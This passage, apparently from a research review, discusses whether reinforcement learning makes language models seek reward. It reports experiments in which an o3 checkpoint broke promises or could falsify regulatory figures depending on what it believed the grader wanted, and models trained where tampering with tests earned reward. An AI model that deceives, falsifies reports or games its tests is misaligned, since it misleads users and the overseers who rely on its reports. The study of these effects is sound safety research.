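In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted. So the late checkpoint broke its promise most often when it believed its developers valued honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report.

The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same high rate before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task did not create the dishonesty. The belief that the grader rewards honesty removed most of it. A developer could therefore make such a model honest by rewarding honesty, but that honesty would depend on the model's belief that a grader was checking.

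These results come from a single training run, and mostly from short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to reveal it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that this ambiguity would make a null result on a new model hard to interpret.

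### Simplicity or reinforcement

Neither the o3 experiment nor the attempt to repeat it measured how simple reward-seeking is. Højmark and colleagues explain their result by arguing that following the grader earns reward under almost any reward function, so reinforcement learning keeps strengthening it. They also argue that the user, the developer and the grader are all natural concepts for a capable model to represent. If so, goals that refer to any of the three should be about equally simple, and simplicity would give the grader little advantage.

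*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives more direct evidence about simplicity. It extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning and predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret (a large shortfall from the best possible reward) to complex policies with low regret. In a small grid world, regret did fall in sharp steps while the local learning coefficient, the theory's measure of complexity, rose. If training favoured reward-seeking mainly because it is simple, one might expect reward-seeking to be strongest early in training, but in the o3 run it grew later. The comparison is loose because nobody has published local learning coefficients for the o3 checkpoints and an agent in a grid world has no concept of a grader.

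In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026) developed a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of reinforcement learning, hypothesises that more varied training is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A policy trains for 2,000 episodes, divided equally among n tasks. Each task has its own trick, and every episode on that task adds 0.02 to the log of the trick's probability relative to other strategies. A general strategy gains only 0.01 per episode, but gains it on every task. It starts out a million times less likely than each trick, which is a difference of −13.8 in logs. After training, the log-odds of the general strategy against any one trick are

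−13.8 + 0.01 × 2,000 − 0.02 × 2,000 / n = 6.2 − 40/n.

With five tasks, the trick is still about six times as likely as the general strategy. With ten, the general strategy is about nine times as likely as the trick. The total amount of training is the same, so each trick is trained half as much when there are ten tasks.

Simplicity affects this calculation only through each strategy's starting probability. If that probability halves with every bit needed to specify the strategy, one that takes 20 more bits than another starts about a million times less likely, but reinforcement can overcome that. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can also become dominant from a low starting probability if training is varied enough, and a lower starting probability requires more variety. The hypothesis is therefore mainly about what gets reinforced, and it could hold even if reward-seeking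 were the more complex strategy.

Variety favours other general strategies just as much. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also helps in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. In the example, "do what the user asked" would gain 0.01 per episode on every task, just as reward-seeking does, so variety alone cannot explain why a model would side with the grader against the user. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, make a similar point about three popular predictions: that AI systems will pursue reward, that they will learn a collection of context-dependent habits, and that they will have almost arbitrary long-term goals. All three are plausible because each kind of system would behave in ways that training rewards.

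Reinforcement can favour satisfying the grader over satisfying the user only when the two conflict, for example when a faulty test accepts bad code. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where tampering with the tests earned full reward. On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. The synthetic documents did not mention test tampering, so the models had learned something broader than how to tamper with tests.

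This supports the reinforcement explanation, but each comparison was with the original model. Training a third version for equally long on tests that nobody could tamper with would show how much of the rise came from the grader's mistakes and how much from reinforcement learning itself. This matters for policies trained on reward models, because reward models also make mistakes. When one scores a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one, a policy that follows the reward model gets more reward than a policy that tries to be accurate.
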